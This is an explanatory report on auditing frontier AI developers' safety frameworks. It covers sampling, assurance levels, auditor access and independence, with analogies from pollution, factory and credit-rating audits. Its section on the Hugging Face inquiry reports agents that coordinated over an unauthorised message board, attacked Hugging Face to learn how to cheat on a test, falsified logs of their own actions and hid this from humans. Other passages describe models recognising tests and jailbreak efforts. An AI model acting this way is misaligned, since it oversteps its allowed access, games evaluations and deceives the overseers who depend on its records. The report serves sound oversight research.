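An auditor often lacks the time to examine every decision and has to draw a random sample. Suppose a developer made 20 release decisions in a year and broke its rules in two of them. If the auditor examines ten, the chance that the first breach is among the ten unexamined decisions is 10/20, and if it is, the chance that the second is also among them is 9/19. The auditor therefore has about a 24% chance of missing both. Examining 15 decisions cuts this to (5/20) × (4/19), or about 5%.

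The table gives the chance of finding no breach at all for other numbers.

| Decisions examined, out of 20 | One breach | Two breaches | Four breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| 10 | 50% | 24% | 4% |
| 15 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling is good at finding widespread problems but can easily miss an isolated one. Since one bad release could lead to a catastrophe, an auditor with only 20 release decisions to review should examine them all. Sampling makes more sense for large sets of records, such as thousands of staff accounts with access to model weights.

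Checking a random sample of days is a poor way to find brief lapses in a safeguard. If a filter was off for one week in a year, an auditor who checks ten random days has about an 82% chance of missing the lapse. Ten days would almost certainly reveal an eleven-month gap, provided the auditor looked at the affected traffic. For a safeguard that has to work all the time, an automatic test every hour is better than a sample of days.

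A different calculation applies to repeated trials of a safeguard. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no trial fails, the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. A filter that blocks all 300 independent test requests could still fail about 1% of the time. If it fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

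Even a 1% failure rate is high for a filter when attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attackers do better than that because their attempts are not independent. They see which requests the filter refuses and adjust the next one. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it and share it with others, so one failure leads to many more. The 3/*n* limit applies only to attempts that resemble the test requests, and an attacker will look for ones that don't. Asking the same 30 questions ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials either.

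An auditor should report how much effort it took to defeat a safeguard and what access the testers had. The outside testers of GPT-5.3-Codex needed an average of 229 hours for each method that worked on every sample request, while the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal method in about ten hours. The two groups may have had different access and standards of success, but a gap that large suggests the result depends heavily on who does the testing.

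### The Hugging Face inquiry

Random sampling is reliable only if the records are complete. Investigators found this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of them and meant to keep each one isolated.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A few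 briefly considered warning a human, but the investigators found none that did.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment from it. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

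At first, OpenAI gave the investigators a much smaller set of transcripts, which grew to about 285. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second visit, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of it.

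OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to an agent. They could not trace the last one. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of untraceable messages is about 4.7%. This supports their estimate that the agents in their transcripts wrote more than 95% of the messages, although the sample alone hardly justifies their wording of "well over 95%". Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators could read a little over 90% of the activity.

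An auditor can use the same method on other evidence that a developer has selected. For instance, if the developer supplies its safety incident reports, the auditor can pick random alerts from the monitoring system and check whether each serious one led to a report.

The third visit also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The known cases were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Anyone auditing AI agents should therefore check whether the model could have altered a log, and compare the log with a second record that the model could not reach.

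The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, which is probably right, but repeating a sample of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

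The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded from the inquiry the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted. The inquiry provides good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI failed to prevent it. It did not establish whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework.

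METR has called for broader investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, these investigations would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with that cause. METR accepts that they could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Why results may not carry over to real use

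Even a well-run test may not predict how a model behaves after release, partly because the model may recognise the test. Test questions often look artificial, and some developers publish descriptions of their tests that later models can read. If a model behaves well only in what looks like a test, the auditor can learn little from a good result about how it behaves with customers.

The Hugging Face incident is direct evidence that models act on beliefs about how people assess them. The agents had read a paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that a scoring system would read their transcripts. Many then looked for ways to make those transcripts appear honest. An auditor can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested, but finding none does not prove that the model was unaware.

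Auditors can also compare results from artificial tests with records of ordinary use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considered the problem of models recognising tests and drew some confidence from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence against common failures but weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, and it doesn't exist for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

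A developer's tests may also be too small in scale. In the Hugging Face case, the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and the investigators thought that together the agents achieved things that a single agent could not have, even over a long run. A developer that tested one agent at a time would probably have underestimated the danger. If a company plans to run thousands of agents at once, the auditor should ask for a test with many agents and check whether the agents in it can communicate.

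Tests can also exaggerate a risk. The designers of the test in the Hugging Face case estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, and the impossible tasks encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. Customers may not often give a model impossible tasks, so cheating could be less common in ordinary use. An auditor could test this by giving agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same kinds of task and comparing how often they break the rules.

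## Choosing the auditor, its access and the level of assurance

A full audit of a safety framework involves rerunning tests of dangerous capabilities, tracing approvals through company records and judging whether attackers could steal a model's weights. Few organisations can do all of this well, so the choice of auditor affects what an audit can find.

### Who could do the work

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm by their knowledge of AI, experience of managing risk and reviewing compliance, reputation, and ability to protect secrets.

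| Kind of firm | Examples | What it can judge well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte | Whether staff followed procedures and kept proper records | Little knowledge of frontier AI |
| Model evaluators | METR, Apollo Research | Whether capability tests and safeguards work | Few staff, and no experience of compliance reviews as of May 2025 |
| Security firms | NCC Group, Mandiant | Whether attackers could break into the company's systems | Little knowledge of AI risks or of how companies govern them |
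| Law firms | Latham & Watkins, Freshfields | What staff knew and did, from interviews and documents | Little ability to assess models or technical security |
| Consulting firms | McKinsey, Accenture | How the company manages risk in general | Little knowledge of frontier AI, and few compliance reviews |
| Specialist AI auditors | BABL AI, Holistic AI | Whether a company meets AI standards such as ISO 42001 | Clients mostly use AI rather than build it, and security is weaker |

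An audit may need more than one kind of firm, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. An accounting firm could have established when OpenAI first wrote down its interpretation of the disputed clause, and a law firm could have questioned the staff who wrote it. But judging whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy would have required an evaluator.

Law firms can offer legal privilege, which in many countries protects what a client tells its lawyers. Staff may speak more openly as a result, but the company may also be able to keep the findings secret, which may not serve the public.

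Government institutes can test models too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can act on websites for its users. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time. Government testers can also draw on national security expertise that private firms may lack. But this collaboration was voluntary and examined a product's security, not whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

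Homewood and colleagues suggest a large accounting firm with specialist subcontractors for a thorough review. This arrangement suits a compliance review, where much of the work is checking records. In an adequacy review, the specialist evaluator should probably lead, because an accounting firm could not tell whether its subcontractor had judged a test correctly. Sharing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible, so one firm should sign the overall conclusion.

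### What internal audit can supply

A company's internal audit function is a team of employees who check other teams' work. Internal auditors know the company well and can look at sensitive material without sending it outside. If they review compliance before the outside auditor arrives, the company can fix simple problems early and spend less on the outside review.

An outside auditor can use the work of a developer's internal auditors after testing it. For example, if the internal auditors examined 40 release records, the outside auditor could re-examine ten chosen at random. If the results match, the outside auditor can spend more time on subjects the internal auditors did not cover.

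Internal auditors cannot replace an outside auditor, because they depend on the company for their pay and careers, and the public cannot easily check their independence. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

### Four kinds of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a review into four kinds. Suppose a developer promised to switch on a filter before customers could use a new model:

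- Structural evidence describes how the company intends to govern itself. An organisation chart could show who is responsible for the filter.
- Procedural evidence describes the steps that carry out those intentions. A release checklist could include the filter, and an email could show that someone approved it.
- Operational evidence shows how people work in practice. Engineers could say in interviews whether they ever skip the checklist, or the auditor could watch them prepare a release.
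- Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them. Logs could show when the filter began to block requests, and the auditor could test it directly.

The cheapest review they describe uses only structural evidence, the middle option adds procedural evidence and staff interviews, and the most thorough uses all four kinds of evidence. The cheapest exposes few secrets, but it would probably have missed a failure like Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap, because the organisation chart would have looked the same throughout. An auditor checking a safeguard therefore needs at least some technical evidence.

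Technical evidence may not explain why people acted as they did. A log can show that someone switched off a filter, for example, but the auditor may need emails or interviews to learn the reason. Those sources become less useful if staff move sensitive discussions elsewhere because they know an auditor will read their messages.

### When to review

A company can commission reviews whenever it likes, hold them at regular intervals, or tie them to events such as a planned release or a serious incident. A company that commissions reviews whenever it likes can pick a moment when its records look good. Regular reviews prevent this, but staff may behave better than usual when one is due. A review before each release takes place when the risk may be rising, but it could delay the release, which companies are likely to resist.

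Homewood and colleagues recommend a review only every 12 months, even in their most thorough option. That is too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year. Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. An auditor would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and look at training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Automatic monitoring would cover software settings that can change daily.

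They also want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor tests a filter in March and the company replaces it in May, readers should know that the March result no longer applies.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor has access to more information and takes less on trust.

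AAL-1 gives limited assurance, and some other professions would not call it an audit. Over a few weeks or months, the auditor tests one AI system by sending requests through an API and reading the replies. The auditor can try several versions of the model and turn some safeguards off, but sees few internal documents and largely accepts the company's account of everything else. The auditor might conclude that a three-week test found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a test could miss abilities that only skilled prompting would reveal, and would provide little evidence about the company's other models.

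METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is close to this level. METR (2026) reports that it received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

AAL-2 gives moderate assurance and takes months. Auditors get partial access to the inner workings of important models, unredacted safety documents, samples of training and test logs, and records of past decisions and incidents. They interview staff from several departments, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They could conclude that the company's test results were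 correct and that it followed its approval process for a particular release. The audit can expose carelessness or selective reporting but may miss a hidden model.

An AAL-3 audit takes several years and gives high assurance. The auditor has full access to all models and can examine any system or decision, interview all relevant staff and review major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor must still trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one member of the audit group is honest and competent. The audit's conclusion could cover the whole company, such as a finding that it carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Someone who believed the company would take any chance to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit in a very high-stakes case.

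AAL-4 gives very high assurance, and its methods are meant to work even if the company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect at short notice, check logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors could conclude that a company kept to agreed restrictions, even after allowing for attempts to evade them. A completely new method of evasion could still defeat the audit.

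In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is compute accounting, which they called technically challenging. It involves tracking how a company uses its computing power so that an auditor can detect undisclosed work. The hardware checks and tamper-evident records for AAL-4 also need more research.

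Some of the obstacles to an AAL-3 audit are institutional, since it needs long-term funding from someone other than the company and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that, last year, its staff used no model above the capability threshold without the required safeguards. To verify this, an auditor needs a complete list of the models staff used, a correct judgement of whether each crossed the threshold, and proof that the safeguards worked throughout.

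| Level | What the auditor could report | What could still make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "The model we tested stayed below the threshold. The company told us it used no other model without the required safeguards." | Another internal model, or an ability the tests missed |
| AAL-2 | "We checked a sample of models and dates and found no use without required safeguards." | A lapse outside the sample, or a hidden model |
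| AAL-3 | "We monitored all known models all year and found no lapse. Computing records rule out a large undisclosed training run." | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
| AAL-4 | "We found no lapse, using methods designed to detect deliberate concealment." | A form of cheating that nobody anticipated |

Computing records can help an auditor rule out secret training runs above a certain size. Suppose the company runs 100,000 chips all year, or 36.5 million chip-days, and the auditor can account for 97% of those chip-days, leaving about 1.1 million unexplained. The company could not have hidden a training run that needed 2 million chip-days, but it could have hidden one that needed 1 million.

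Even perfect computing records would not be enough to verify the claim, because a developer can switch off the monitoring on a known model without using extra chips. The auditor would also need logs from the safeguards.

Better access doesn't make a vague threshold clear, as METR found with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The same problem might arise in an AAL-4 audit, so the auditor should report uncertainty about the threshold separately from the assurance level.

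### What deep access costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at least $1 million. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low when auditors have to read the records of many AI agents, since the short Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits.

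The review also takes staff time, because employees sit for interviews and lawyers decide which documents to release. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the auditor's requests and involving lawyers early. Some of the costs of a review don't depend on the company's size, so a full review may be too expensive for small developers.

The stronger objection to deep access is that auditors might leak training methods or reveal a weakness that helps someone steal a model's weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure isn't specific to auditors, so it shows that outside access carries a risk, but not how large the risk from an audit would be.

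Other industries have ways to reduce this risk. When one company considers buying another, a separate "clean team" may examine confidential files and report only what the buyer needs to know. An AI developer could give auditors monitored laptops, let them read the most sensitive documents only in a secure room, and log every file they open. It could also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

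The auditor also needs protection from the company. If developers can watch an auditor's tests, they can train later models to pass them. In one experiment, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure hardware to keep each side's material hidden from the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, this method had worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

Testing can be dangerous even when nobody leaks anything. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners found incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. An auditor who lowers a model's safeguards for a test therefore needs an environment that can contain the model.

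These risks justify precautions, but a company could also use them as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators resolve disputes over access quickly. They also want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

### Promised reviews and embedded evaluators

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance with their frameworks, but it remains unclear whether either has completed one. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but it mainly assessed the company's arguments about risk and did not check whether Anthropic had kept its procedural commitments.

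In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators from other organisations, who would work inside each company for a long period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised these evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed.

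Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in the largest banks. But Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, unlike bank supervision, which a bank cannot end by ending a contract.

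METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

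Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership.

METR's arrangement gives it much of the access that an AAL-2 audit needs, and in some respects more. The arrangement falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access to every model. METR could also use its access to conduct a compliance review, but the access alone does not oblige it to.

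### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, these organisations will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. The table uses details from the announcements, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces.

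| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a second study, on monitoring |
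| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

METR's study could find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Apollo will check whether reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, has rewarded models for undermining their developers. Few outsiders have had the access needed to investigate either question.

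But none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. The announced work also leaves out other parts of a framework audit:

- whether OpenAI correctly rates its models' biological and cyber capabilities
- whether its filters stop customers from misusing them
- whether it protects model weights from theft
- whether the right people approve releases after seeing the right evidence

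Government institutes test some of the biological and cyber risks, but nobody checks the company's decisions against its framework. The closest planned work to such a check is a second Transluce study, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027 and in which Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

The agreements also limit whom the evaluators can talk to. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can approach freely. If other employees contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

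OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. But the published terms themselves give Apollo far less access than an employee would have.

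Apollo's publication terms are better than its terms for interviews. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its report. To publish something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This is a clear improvement on METR's June evaluation, which OpenAI had to approve before publication.

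### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Both men say OpenAI linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety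 organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an internal investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside evaluators.

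Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot share without exposing confidential information. Even then, its decision could discourage other employees from speaking to auditors, because they cannot tell what the three did wrong. The researchers warned OpenAI's leadership that their former colleagues were already afraid.

A list of approved employees could reassure the people on it that OpenAI allows them to talk to evaluators. But it could also deter employees who are not on it, and they may be the ones who know about a problem. A better arrangement would give all relevant staff written permission to answer an auditor's questions on all but a few specified subjects. The auditor could then interview them privately without telling managers who had raised a concern.

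## Keeping the auditor independent of the company it audits

Even an auditor that staff talk to freely may soften its findings if the company decides whether to hire it again. Audited companies usually do make that decision. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

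### The auditor's incentive

An auditor that finds a breach and cares only about money will report it only if

*p* × *L* > *F*

Here *p* is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, *L* is what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and other clients, and *F* is the future fees it would lose by reporting the breach.

Suppose an auditor would lose $5 million in future fees by reporting a developer's breach. If it hides the breach, it sees a 5% chance of discovery, which would cost it $40 million. The expected loss from hiding the breach is 5% × $40 million = $2 million, so the auditor is $3 million better off keeping quiet. With the other two figures unchanged, it would gain by reporting only if the chance of discovery rose above 12.5%, the cost of discovery rose above $100 million, or the future fees fell below $2 million.

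| Reform | *p* × *L* | *F* | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $5 million | Hiding the breach |
| A second body repeats one audit in five | $9.6 million | $5 million | Reporting it |
| The loss on discovery triples to $120 million | $6 million | $5 million | Reporting it |
| A limit on contract length halves the future fees | $2 million | $2.5 million | Hiding it |
| An outside body chooses and pays the auditor | $2 million | $0 | Reporting it |

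If a repeat audit always exposes a hidden breach, as in the second row, *p* rises to 20% + (80% × 5%) = 24%. A bonus for accurate reports would also help by adding to the left side of the formula.

Real auditors care about more than money, and a reputation for honesty can be valuable. But an auditor can usually please a client without lying outright, for example by calling a breach a minor gap or choosing an easy test. These choices are harder to expose than a false statement, so *p* is lower for them.

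### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the industrial Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants could reportedly buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), when a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements. In the formula, losing certification made *L* large, but *p* stayed low because auditors' work was rarely checked.

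Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
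- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants under the old system reported paying.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

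Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants audited under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' results with independent measurements.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

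"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have favoured readings in this range because they made a plant appear compliant without being suspiciously low. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result.

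Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the journal article shows a fall in water pollution and no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

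The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because they were the most likely to be punished. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or disconnected the plant's power over 70% of the time. When a reading was below one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits of AI developers may change little if nobody acts on them.

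The experiment tested the four reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but they measured only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with auditors.

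Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can, and plants pay a fixed price. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's national rules also assign auditors at random. Random assignment does not settle who pays, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for central or pooled fees so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

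Repeat visits worked in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same chimney days later. At an AI developer, a second team could rerun a capability test on the same model version or draw a fresh sample of release records. But it could not take a similar measurement of whether a catastrophe is "very unlikely", so repeat checks would do less to keep auditors honest about such judgements.

### What factory auditors report

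Factors other than money also influence auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The company checked whether factories followed brands' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and controlled for the number of earlier audits, so differences between good and bad factories alone do not explain the results.

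Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no independent count of violations, so they could show that some teams reported fewer violations but not which ones those teams had missed. They suspect that returning auditors find fewer because they look again at the things they noticed before and grow friendly with managers, rather than because the factory has fixed the problems from the last visit.

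Evaluators now embedded at AI companies learn how a company operates by working beside its employees, but they could also adopt the company's assumptions. METR could replace one or two members of the team at a time, because replacing everyone every few months would lose what the team had learned. It could also ask someone who has never worked at the company to challenge each draft.

### Credit ratings before 2008

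Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Investors relied on the ratings, but the banks chose the agencies and could take their business to a more generous one. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

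The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as underestimating how far house prices could fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that commercial pressure played a part. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

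In 2015, Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims about ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis. By then, the analysts and managers responsible had long since collected their salaries and bonuses. A large *L* may therefore do little to deter people if it falls on their employer years later.

In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that banks would pay for ratings upfront. A bank could no longer make payment depend on the result, but it could still choose a different agency next time, so the agreement left *F* largely intact.

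### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, to certify the dam's stability, and the subsidiary had certified it as stable about four months before the collapse.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the dam, where 1 means a structure is about to fail. Specialists had recommended at least 1.3. Months before TÜV SÜD certified the dam, one of the engineers wrote in an email that he expected Vale to press the firm to sign even if the dam did not pass. Brazilian prosecutors later alleged that Vale rewarded consultants who certified its dams and dropped those who would not. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

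Whatever the courts conclude, the arrangement was bad. Few people outside the two companies could have challenged the calculation before the dam failed. If discovery depends on a disaster, an auditor who sincerely thinks the disaster unlikely will also think *p* is small, even though *L* would be enormous. The same problem could arise when an AI developer claims that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

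### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators get money from developers, philanthropists and governments, and many also depend on developers for access. METR took no payment for its inquiry into OpenAI's agents, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it takes none from AI companies or their employees. But METR discloses that it uses some companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and that this and its work on unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

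Refusing fees therefore reduces *F*, but not to zero, because an evaluator that loses access to the next model cannot do its most useful work. Buying access would not solve the problem, because unreleased models are not for sale and the computing bill for a large inquiry could exhaust a nonprofit's budget.

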